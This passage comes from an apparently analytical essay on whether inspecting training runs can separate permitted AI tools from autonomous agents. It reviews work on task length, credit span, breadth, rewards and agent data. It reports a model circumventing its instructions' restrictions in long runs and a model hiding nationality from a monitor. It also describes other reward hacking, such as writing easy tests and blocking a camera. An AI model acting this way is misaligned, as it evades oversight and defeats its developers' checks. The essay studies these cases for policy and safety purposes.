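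Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a regulator raised a cap from 5 minutes to 25, it would barely change how capable a model must be to reach it.

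Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks METR's charts greatly overstate what models can do in real work. His analysis of company data puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. He also finds that the horizon is growing more slowly. Still, OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, reports that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A cap on task length based on real work would start lower and would still become outdated, though perhaps more slowly.

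### What OpenAI found in longer runs

The best evidence that task length marks a real difference comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which describes OpenAI's experience with an unreleased general-purpose model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. After the model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to it.

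Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes got past restrictions or did things its instructions didn't allow. In some cases each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

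OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long rollouts, so it trained the new model to retain them better. When it then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

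Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account. But he argued that OpenAI had mostly learned to catch the behaviour, while the model still tended to put its goal above its instructions. His criticism is somewhat too broad, because OpenAI also trained the model to behave better, but better monitoring can't show that a model has stopped attempting the behaviour.

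The account gives a regulator reason to require longer tests for models that train on longer tasks, since tests made for short sessions can miss behaviour that appears only after many failed attempts. It is weaker evidence for a boundary between tools and agents, because OpenAI did not compare otherwise identical models trained on short and long tasks, and it gives no length at which the failures began. The model's best-known achievement was also an answer to a bounded question, and people could check that answer before deciding what to do with it. Many supporters of a tools-only rule would want to keep a system that produces such answers.

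### Limiting how far reward flows back

A regulator could restrict the credit span without shortening rollouts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method that does this, described in *MONA* (2025). They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers don't want, and especially plans in which an early step makes cheating possible later.

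Ordinary RL trains each action on its own reward and on the discounted rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards. It trains the action aᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, only on

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

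In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a small program and then wrote the program. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program's score depended on passing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy tests score 0.8 and the program then scores 1.0, while thorough tests score 0.9 and the program 0.6. Ordinary RL compares the totals, 1.8 and 1.5, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the test scores alone, 0.8 and 0.9, so it favours thorough tests. The real runs followed this pattern. Ordinary RL earned more reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

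In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject the loan. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten version, and the monitor rarely caught it. Under MONA, changing the stated nationality did not affect the model's performance.

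The last experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. It could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in a second box. The agent learned to do this with a longer credit span but not with a span of one step. When the overseer's judgements were noisier, the agent needed a longer span to do the intended task well.

An inspector could read this limit from the training code. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version in which a setting, M, controls how many further steps of reward can influence an action. Setting this limit doesn't require an estimate of how hard the task is, as a cap on human time would. The limit applies to what the training rewards, so the model can still take as many steps as it needs, whereas a cap on tool calls would restrict the steps themselves.

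The inspector would have to check more than M, because a developer could call an entire rollout one step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. This definition would prevent most such relabelling, though a single step could still contain a very long script. The inspector would also have to check what the overseer's approval is based on. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the model went back to secretly using nationality, even though the credit span was still one step.

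A model trained with a short credit span can still be an agent, however. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to produce agents that can plan, and they note that a model trained this way can still act over many steps. The maths solver and bug fixer described earlier learned from a final score spread over the whole rollout. An inspector who treated a long credit span as a sign of an agent would therefore flag many permitted tools today and could miss an agent trained with MONA. A regulator could require short spans, but models would then miss useful strategies that no overseer recognises in advance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

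### From short tasks to longer ones

Any limit on the length of training tasks would be easy to get around if models trained on short tasks could do long ones. They might be able to, because a small gain in reliability at each step lets a model finish many more steps. Suppose a task fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. If practice on short tasks raises its reliability to 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing about 693. A scaffold could also divide a long task into short ones.

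In real tasks, a model may notice an error and recover, or it may forget an instruction and make every later step worse. OpenAI found that its models forgot instructions during long rollouts and that training helped, which suggests that short tasks don't teach everything a long one requires. NVIDIA's claim that earlier models deteriorated after 30 to 50 steps is consistent with this, but it comes from a promotional page that gives no details of the test.

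Zhang, Song and colleagues trained a model with simulated tools on tasks of at most 30 turns. Its score improved on the customer-service test that can require 200 turns, but remained below those of the two stronger open models. Training on short tasks therefore seems to help with longer ones without fully replacing practice on them. A firmer answer would require training copies of the same model with different length limits and equal computation, then testing them on tasks longer than any they had practised.

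## Does the breadth of tasks or the kind of reward separate them?

A tools-only rule prohibits agents that are both general and autonomous, so an inspector could test the breadth of the training, meaning the number and variety of its tasks and environments. An auction-bidding bot may learn by RL over thousands of steps, and tests for RL, tool calls or length could all flag it. A breadth test would correctly pass it because it only bids.

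### AlphaFold, where the test works

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It trains on data about proteins, with no shops, code repositories or websites, and it outputs positions in space, so it has no way to write a command. An inspector with the declared recipe could confirm this from the list of data and the output format, then re-run part of the training to check that the list was accurate. A developer who wanted to hide a general agent in such a run would have to change both the data and the output format, and the inspector would notice.

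The Future of Life Institute also treats AlphaFold as narrow, along with autonomous vehicles and image generators. But its definition of "strong generality" is hard to apply to training. The definition includes wide scope, a significant ability to learn new tasks, and the ability to perform tasks that nobody deliberately trained the model to do. An inspector can't establish that last property from a list of training tasks. One of the Institute's examples of a general system is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. The same method works for all of these games, but each trained copy plays only one, so an inspector who watched a copy learn chess would see training about as narrow as AlphaFold's.

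Pretraining makes a language model broad before post-training begins, so a developer can post-train it in a single environment and still end up with a general system. Narrowness is therefore good evidence of tool training only when all of the training is narrow, as AlphaFold's is.

### A chat assistant needs breadth too

Most tools-only proposals would permit a general chat assistant. People ask such an assistant about tax, recipes and broken spreadsheets, so a developer who wants it to use software well for all of these has to train it in many settings.

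Training a model with RL in one setting often helps it little in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one of five environments (an online shop, search questions, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world) and tested them in all five. Household training raised the 7-billion-weight model's household score from 26.6% to 92.0%, but raised its scores in the other four environments by an average of only 3.1 points. Grid-world training lowered the model's shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Training on a mixture of environments gave consistently strong results.

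These results suggest that a developer can't easily build a general agent without training it on a broad range of tasks. Regulators want a separating feature that is hard to avoid, but developers of general assistants can't avoid breadth either. A breadth test might miss few general agents, but it would wrongly flag almost every general assistant.

### Why counting environments fails

A regulator could set a threshold on the number of training environments if agents needed many more than assistants. This was more plausible when people had to build each environment by hand, work that *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) automated.

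The environments started as written descriptions of software functions, such as one that searches for events and one that books hotels. A language model tidied the descriptions, invented a small database with three to five consistent records per scenario, and wrote working Python code for each function, so that a booking actually changed the database. Automatic tests checked the code, and the system repaired or discarded whatever failed. About 20% of the sets of functions were dropped, mostly because they relied on outside services or live data that a small database couldn't imitate. This left 422 environments with 4,438 tools.

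The system also generated the tasks, starting from the solutions. A language model identified which functions need results from others (booking a hotel for a concert requires the concert's date and place). A program picked a sequence of calls that respected these dependencies and filled in real values from the database. The language model then wrote a user's request that required exactly this sequence. Zhou and colleagues ran each solution to check it and dropped any task that another model failed eight times.

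Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different numbers of environments and tested it on two outside benchmarks, one for tool use over several messages and one for customer service.

| Training environments | BFCL-v3 (tool use) | τ²-Bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 27.9% |
| 100 | 35.0% | 27.3% |
| 200 | 35.8% | 27.6% |
| 300 | 36.0% | 32.1% |
| 422 | 37.5% | 32.4% |

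The first 100 environments produced most of the gain on one benchmark and none on the other. Zhou and colleagues credit the improvement to the variety of environments, but they kept at most ten tasks per environment, so the larger sets presumably also contained more tasks. The results don't point to a number of environments at which an assistant becomes an agent.

Even 422 is small by current standards. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an open pipeline that generated 1,000 environments, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100,000. In the largest collection here, *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned changes to public code repositories into 807,693 environments, all about software. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, by contrast, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models one general-purpose sandbox and tested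 them in it on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biomedicine, among other things. An inspector who judged breadth by the number of environments would rank *SWE-Universe* above this sandbox, even though the sandbox was used for a wider range of subjects.

It isn't even clear what counts as one environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a language model that predicts what software would return after each action. The team used it to simulate 4,000 environments for office work, coding, email and browsing, all derived from a small number of real sessions. These could be counted as 4,000 environments or as one. RL with this simulator raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks by 4.3 and 7.1 points. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the changes were +1.3 and −0.1, so the gains depended heavily on the quality of the simulation. A developer facing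 a cap on environments could also put all of ToolVerse's functions behind one interface and declare a single environment.

An inspector could measure variety instead. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of training tasks in each subject, one simple measure is

V = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

A run with only software tasks has a V of 1, and a run split equally between software and office work has a V of 2. But a run with 90% software and 10% office work has a V of only 1.22, even if the office work includes 80,000 tasks. V also depends on who defines the subjects. If the inspector counts 12 programming languages as separate subjects, a pure coding run can score 12.

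According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), how well an agent transfers to unfamiliar environments depends on how much information the training environments contain and how much planning they require, so variety of subjects may not be what produces general skill. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent saw consistently improved transfer, and a developer could do that without adding any subjects.

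### Coding is narrow training with a wide reach

A coding assistant is the awkward middle case. All its post-training may be about software, but people can do almost any computer work by writing code. Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe a model that had to predict the properties of chemical compounds from their names alone. It installed a chemistry program that converts names into molecular structures, and continued from there. The researchers had not trained it to do this. (The sandbox did not help everywhere. GPT-5's score rose by 10.1 points in mathematics and fell by 6.8 in biomedicine.)

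If coding practice also makes a model better at unrelated work, subject labels are an even weaker guide to the result. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta with Llama 3.3, a general model with 70 billion weights. During training, the model received a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem, and wrote a repair. It called no tools, and nobody ran the code. The reward was −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the repair matched the one programmers had accepted.

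The trained model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, using a scaffold that generated 500 candidate repairs per problem and selected one. Wei and colleagues then tested the model on other kinds of tasks and compared it with a version trained on supervised examples instead.

| Test | Before | Supervised examples | RL on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
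| Using code libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions) | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| Predicting a program's input / output (CRUXEval) | 60.5 / 61.9 | 68.4 / 75.1 | 71.6 / 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format (MATH) | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient format (MATH) | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

The table only weakly supports Wei and colleagues' claim that the model acquired general reasoning skills. The large gains are in reasoning about code, and the model uses libraries no better than the original did. The only tests outside software are of mathematics and general knowledge. The gain in mathematics shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.8 when the grader accepts other answer formats, and the gain in general knowledge is a third of a point. RL on software avoided the losses that supervised training caused on several tests,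 but the model had most of its breadth before the RL started.

SWE-RL trained on single replies, so it can't show the effect of practice with a command line. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a much larger model on 1,700 multi-step tasks in code repositories and at the command line. Its score on Terminal-Bench 3, which includes tasks in science, hardware and media, rose from 1.4% to 12.1%. On a test of building complete systems over several hours, its success rate rose from one in 20 to five in 20. All the tests still took place on a computer through code, and all three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks of this kind. They also cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a score on software repair from 20.5% to 26.3%. If that result holds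 up, training on software tasks can improve performance in other subjects, and training in other subjects can improve performance on software tasks.

Other results show less transfer between tasks. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) cites a finding that agents trained to fix reported bugs don't transfer reliably even to writing tests. In *Rufus-Air*, a training stage for coding agents changed scores in competition maths and instruction-following by less than half a point.

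The evidence that coding practice improves unrelated skills is mixed. Even if it doesn't improve them, a breadth test doesn't work for coding assistants, because they have general knowledge from pretraining and can use it through the command line. If the inspector treats software as one narrow subject, an autonomous agent that works through code will pass, but treating it as broad will flag every coding assistant.

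### One reward for two products

An inspector could also look at the kind of reward, which may be human preference, an automatic check of the result, a checklist, or approval of individual steps. Each might seem to suit a particular kind of product.

The same kind of reward can score very different tasks. People can compare two finished projects as well as two replies, so training on human preference doesn't necessarily indicate a chat model. A chat model can also be trained without a separate preference model, as DeepSeek did with the model behind its chatbot. Automatic checks can score both maths answers and shop orders. Checklists are used to score research reports, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* used generated checklists to score multi-step office work.

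MONA produces agents even though it relies on approval of single steps, the kind of reward that sounds most like tool training. ToolVerse also scores single turns, but with an automatic check. A turn earns 1 if it includes all the tool calls in the known solution and 0 otherwise, and it gets credit for later turns only if it was itself correct. Suppose three turns earn 1, 0 and 1, and each further turn of delay halves the credit. The first turn gets 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the two later turns. The second gets no credit for the third turn's success because it was itself incorrect.

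Zhou and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model with this method and with standard GRPO. On tool use, it scored 37.5% with this method and 35.3% with GRPO. On customer service, it scored 32.4% and 30.1%. The kind of reward affected how well the training worked, but both versions did the same tasks.

The overlap is clearest with the reward "the tests pass". Mehta and colleagues' version for code repositories is

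R = g × (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

Each F is 1 if the program passes one check of the requested change and 0 if it fails. The gate, g, is 1 if everything that worked before still works and 0 otherwise. A repair that passes 3 of 12 checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature scores 0.

Suppose a developer trains two products with this formula. One suggests a repair, which a programmer can accept or ignore. The other is an autonomous engineer that finds the fault, repairs it and puts the new version into service without waiting for anyone's approval. In training, the scorer applies each product's repairs to a copy of the program and runs the same tests. It calculates R before the last step, where the repair is either suggested or put into service, so that step has no effect on R. Karnofsky's tool and agent differed only in that step.

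Projects already use such rewards on tasks of very different lengths. Wei and colleagues scored single replies. They compared text instead of running tests, partly because running real software is expensive. *Rufus-Air* runs the tests after tens to hundreds of tool calls. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSWE, a software agent rewarded only for verified completion of its task.

### What a reward leaves out

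A developer that says it rewarded a model when "the tests pass" may not be describing what it actually rewarded. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent write the scoring scripts for their environments. Some scripts only searched the program's source code for text that a correct repair would contain, without running the program, so they could approve a repair that didn't work. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scripts, 85.0% distinguished the faulty program from the repaired one, but only 77.8% did so without such a shortcut. Chen and colleagues added a detector that rejects the shortcuts, but they still found tests that didn't match the task description. An inspector would have to read the scripts to find out what was rewarded, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them.

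Even a perfect grading script would record only the result. If one model has learned to do what the user asked, and another has learned to make tests pass by any available means, both may write the same good repair for a bug, and both would then score 1. The difference may appear only later, when a test is wrong or a permission restriction blocks the repair. The reward influences what a model learns, but the inspector can't infer the model's aims from the reward formula.

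An inspector can still learn something about safety from the formula. Mehta and colleagues' gate penalises a model for breaking what already worked, and in the cases they examined, the trained model took more care to avoid this. A regulator might reasonably require such a gate, but it would be as useful in a suggestion tool as in an autonomous engineer, so it wouldn't help an inspector tell them apart.

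### Clear cases and the contested middle

Breadth and reward are more useful together, particularly if the inspector also checks whether the model trains on single replies or over many steps.

| What the inspector finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| One kind of data and one kind of output throughout, as in AlphaFold | A narrow tool, whatever the reward |
| Multi-step RL on one job, such as bidding, without a pretrained language model | A narrow autonomous system, which Aguirre would allow |
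| Broad pretraining, then single replies scored by human preference | A chat model, though someone could add a scaffold |
| Broad pretraining, then multi-step RL on software, scored by tests | A coding assistant or an autonomous engineer |
| Broad pretraining, then multi-step RL in many fields, with several kinds of reward | A general assistant or a general agent |
| Broad pretraining, then multi-step RL in many fields, scored only on a simulated company's profit | Probably an agent |

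The first two rows are reliable because a developer can't easily get a general agent from training that is narrow from the start. The last row is an invented case and would be easy to disguise. A developer could replace profit as the reward with a checklist of what a good manager does, which would make the run look like the one in the row above.

The contested cases are coding training runs and broad training runs with several kinds of reward. They include the runs that produced OpenAI's codex-1, DeepSeek-V4 and most of the assistants that a tools-only rule is meant to leave on the market.

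## Agents that arise without agent training

Most candidate features fail because permitted tools have them too. An inspector can also wrongly pass an agent that never went through multi-step tool-using RL. Under Premise 3, developers train prohibited agents with such RL. The large developers do, but researchers have also produced working agents by running a finished model in a loop, by showing a model a few dozen demonstrations, by training it on single steps, and by having it predict transcripts of other agents' work.

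The implications of these results for an inspector depend on whether the last training step *created* the ability to work as an agent or only *activated* it. Training creates an ability if the model could not do the task before, however often it tried. It activates an ability if the model could already do the task occasionally, or in another format, and now does it reliably. If the last step only activated the ability, the inspector can still look for the earlier training that created it, but there may be very little earlier training to find if the last step created the ability with little training.

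### A loop of about 100 lines

mini-SWE-agent is a scaffold from the researchers who built SWE-bench. As Gulati (2025) explains in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, its loop extracts a command from the text of the model's reply, runs it in an ordinary command line and returns the output. The model therefore doesn't need a special format for tool calls. According to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, the agent itself takes about 100 lines of Python, with a little more code to connect the model and start the run.

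In this loop, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. The loop has no special tools or planning structure, so any difference in score should come from the model. The SWE-bench team therefore uses this loop to compare models.

Anyone with access to a suitable model can build such an agent without training anything, so there is no final run to inspect. The result shows that an agent needs little code, but it is almost no evidence about how much training one needs, because Google very probably trained Gemini 3 Pro for agent work. A loop can't make up for a model that handles software badly, as the small maths models did until researchers trained them to use Python.

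### Seventy-eight demonstrations

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) claim in *LIMI* that a model can become a much better agent by imitating just 78 examples. They collected 60 requests from working programmers and researchers, and had GPT-5 write 18 more based on changes to public code repositories. Four doctoral students then worked through each request with GPT-5 in a command-line program, trying again until they succeeded. The records of these sessions contain the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results and the students' replies. They average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000.

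Xiao and colleagues used these records to train GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and a smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air. The training was supervised, with no RL. For comparison, they trained GLM-4.5 on three existing collections of agent demonstrations. They tested the models on AgencyBench, which has ten long tasks, such as building a board game with a computer opponent. The score averages three measures of how much the model gets right and how many rounds of feedback it needs.

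| Starting model | Demonstrations added | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | None | 45.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 78 (LIMI) | 73.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 260 (coding agent) | 29.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 7,610 (web agent) | 36.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 10,000 (coding agent) | 47.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 78 (LIMI) | 34.3% |

The gain on AgencyBench is large, but the benchmark suits this training unusually well. It comes from the same research group, covers the same two kinds of work as the demonstrations (software and research), and ran in the same command-line program. On seven scores from other benchmarks, the model's average rose only from 42.1% to 45.6% with that program, and by about one point without it. Xiao and colleagues report a rise from 43.0% to 57.2%, but their average includes AgencyBench.

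Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the program. On a test of customer service in retail, the original GLM-4.5 scored 52.6% without the program and 36.8% with it, so the program seems to have lowered its score. After training on the 78 demonstrations, the model's score with the program rose to 45.6%, while its score without it fell slightly to 49.1%.

GLM-4.5 was also already an agent. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu AI included large numbers of synthetic agent transcripts in the model's *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model still learns mainly by predicting text, but from more specialised data. The company then used RL to train an agent specialist on web search and software repair, and trained the final model on the outputs of this and other specialists. Before Xiao and colleagues' experiment, GLM-4.5 could already solve 64.2%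 of SWE-bench Verified. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few demonstrations can activate an ability the model already has, at least in a familiar setting, but almost no evidence that they can create one.

### Single steps that prepare a model for agent work

Yang, Wang and colleagues at Moonshot AI tested a less obvious kind of transfer in *Kimi-Dev* (2025). They first trained a model for a fixed workflow in which ordinary code, not the model, decides the order of the steps. The model picks the file that probably contains a bug, writes a repair, and separately writes a test for the bug, each in a single reply.

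The starting model was Qwen2.5-72B, a pretrained model with 72 billion weights. It was mid-trained on about 150 billion tokens of software data, then trained to imitate worked examples of long reasoning, and then trained by RL on single replies, with a reward for repairs that passed all the tests. The workflow solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified with 40 candidate repairs and 40 candidate tests per problem, and 48.0% with one of each.

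Yang and colleagues turned this model into an agent by training it to imitate 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, trying to repair software in many steps. The new agent chose its own commands and could take up to 100 turns. Although it had no multi-step RL of its own, it solved 48.6% of the problems in a single attempt, about the same as an earlier Claude model.

Yang and colleagues gave the same demonstrations to the plain pretrained model and to copies saved after mid-training, after the reasoning examples and after RL. The plain model needed about 400 million tokens of demonstrations to reach its best result. The copy saved after RL matched that result with about 8 million tokens, or 100 attempts. The plain model's results also stopped improving much after about 50 turns in a session, while the copy saved after RL was still making progress beyond 70. Practice on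 single replies had apparently helped the model make progress over many steps.

The agent located a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, that the workflow could not. A parent class was missing a line, and none of the workflow's 40 attempts found the right file. The agent's first repair also failed, but after running a test and seeing the failure, it wrote a short script to check every parent class and found the one that lacked the line. Agents built from the three earlier copies kept switching between the wrong files.

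Most of the agents' success still came from the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues' counts imply that, with all 5,016 demonstrations, the agent built from the plain model succeeded in about 39% of attempts, compared with 48% for the agent built from the copy saved after RL. The copy saved after mid-training caught up with the RL copy once both had been trained on about 200 demonstrations.

The mid-training also wasn't purely single-step, since its data included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent sessions, in which a model opened files, searched them by keyword and edited them. Yang and colleagues repeated this part four times, so it made up roughly a quarter of the 150 billion tokens. The RL copy's advantage with very few demonstrations must come from the later stages, because the mid-trained copy had seen the same sessions. But citing *Kimi-Dev* as an agent that grew out of single-step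 training alone overstates the result.

### Agent behaviour as text to predict

A transcript of an agent at work is a long piece of text, so a model can learn from it exactly as it learns from a book. For a transcript with tokens y₁ to y_n, training tries to make this quantity small:

L(θ) = −[ln π_θ(y₁) + ln π_θ(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln π_θ(y_n | all earlier tokens)]

Here π_θ is the probability that the model gives to each token. Suppose the transcript shows an error message and then a command to rerun the tests, which for simplicity we treat as one token. The command adds 2.30 to the total if the model gives it a 10% chance, but only 0.69 if training raises that chance to 50%. The update makes the model more likely to respond to an error by rerunning the tests, even though no software runs during the update and nothing scores an attempt. In their survey of agent adaptation, Jiang and colleagues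 treat this kind of imitation and RL as two ways to optimise the same objective.

The agent that the model imitates may itself have been trained with RL. The training is then distillation, with RL in one run and imitation in another. Both runs can take place at one company, as with Zhipu AI's specialists, or at different companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had obtained over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and said that those exchanges focused on agentic coding, tool use and orchestration. These are one competitor's accusations, but they indicate the possible scale.

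Developers now put agent transcripts into training well before the stage where an inspector would expect them. Chen and colleagues, who built the large collection of software environments described earlier, also used it to produce 500,000 successful transcripts in five scaffolds. They trained a model on these as 30 billion tokens of mid-training. They didn't mask the software's output, so the model learned to predict what the command line would return as well as what the agent would type. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an open recipe with 39.4 billion tokens of transcripts. In a snapshot of 859,176 of these transcripts, 17% had one model turn and about a third had more than 20.

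Some of these transcripts describe work that no agent did. In *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), a language model is given a finished code repository and generates a series of steps that could plausibly have produced it, including the tool calls and their results. The steps may contain mistakes, but the series always ends in real code. The researchers then use these generated transcripts for pretraining.

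*Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports one of the clearer tests of whether such data help. It compares a small model given 340 billion tokens of agent-related mid-training with a version that skipped this stage but had equivalent post-training. Scores on a benchmark of agent skills rose by more than 6% over the mid-training stage, and a large part of the gain came in the first 34 billion tokens. After post-training, the model with mid-training still did better on tests of research, software repair and tool use. A regulator who looked only for RL would have seen the same post-training in both versions.

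### Has the ability been there all along?

A common way to separate activation from creation is to let a model try many times. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its success rate from 2% to 50% makes the model far more useful, but it activates an ability the model already had. If the success rate is zero, more attempts don't help, and training that raises it above zero has created an ability.

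Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model abilities it lacked before training. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the limits of the original model as "largely unbreached" by RL with checkable rewards, though it also covers methods meant to overcome them. Earlier studies had found that on maths problems without tools, the original model catches up with the trained one if both get enough attempts. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai and Shao tested whether this also holds for agents by varying both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use. They found that the trained agent's lead instead grew with more attempts on tasks where a solution combines steps that the original model could not put together alone.

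If Zhai and Shao are right, a test for agentic RL checks for something important, and agents built by cheaper methods may be weaker. But RL isn't the only training that can extend what a model can do. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) compares an older mid-training recipe with one that includes agent transcripts, and reports a higher pass@k on a customer-service benchmark for the recipe with transcripts. Before agentic RL began, text prediction had already widened the range of tasks the model could sometimes do.

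### Models with little or no agent data

The experiments would be better evidence of whether further training created the agent behavior if the starting models had not been trained on examples of agents at work. That is hard to ensure, because the web now contains many discussions and logs of AI agents, and developers rarely publish all their pretraining data.

The cleanest case is talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Unless some later text slipped in, that data contained no computer programs or transcripts of AI agents. The same team trained a twin model on modern web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

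Both models then had supervised training on recorded attempts at software repair from SWE-smith, the collection that *Kimi-Dev* also used. The older model trained on 100,000 such attempts, according to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder* page. Its tuner tested it five times in the mini-SWE-agent loop on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and it solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16, an average of 4.48%. The modern model scored 5.75%, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* page.

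This is evidence of creation. A model with no knowledge of computers learned to navigate a repository and repair about one bug in 22, without RL, and modern pretraining added only about 1.3 points. But the training took 100,000 demonstrations instead of 78, and all of them covered the same kind of work as the test. The resulting agent is also very weak, since Gemini 3 Pro solved about three-quarters of nearly the same problems with the same loop. The 1.3-point gap between the model and its modern twin may mean only that both were too small for their pretraining to make much difference. The scores come from model pages and have not been independently replicated.

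Slight evidence suggests that the older model's general skills helped. *Introducing talkie* reports that models trained on text from before 1931 could solve some simple Python problems when they saw other examples first and had 100 tries. In one problem, the model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it had to write the decoder. It copied the code and changed the plus sign to a minus.

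*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) provides evidence from a far stronger model, whose pretraining "sees almost no agent interactions". NVIDIA gave the same supervised training, about 33 billion tokens, to the pretrained model and to a copy that had also been through mid-training with software data and a few agent transcripts. The model without mid-training already scored well in NVIDIA's usual scaffold, but mid-training mattered more in other scaffolds. So a strong pretrained model may need little agent data before post-training. However, 33 billion tokens is far more than a handful of demonstrations, and the pretraining data may have included some agent interactions.

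Other developers put more weight on what pretraining lacks. *REDSearcher* (2026), on search agents, describes a "pronounced capability gap" between a pretrained model and one that can act, read the result and change its plan. *MidTool* (2026) found that models which know how to call a tool can still fail to plan over several turns, ask for missing information, put calls in the right order or recover from errors. Both papers propose mid-training to fill the gap, so their authors have a reason to stress it. But *Kimi-Dev* similarly reports that agents starting from a generic pretrained model often use tools badly or repeat the same action endlessly.

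There is strong evidence that agent abilities a model already has can be activated with little effort, but only weak evidence that they can be created as easily in a model that lacks them. Every capable agent in these experiments had learned from agent behaviour at some stage, through RL, demonstrations or transcripts.

### Why the last run may reveal the least

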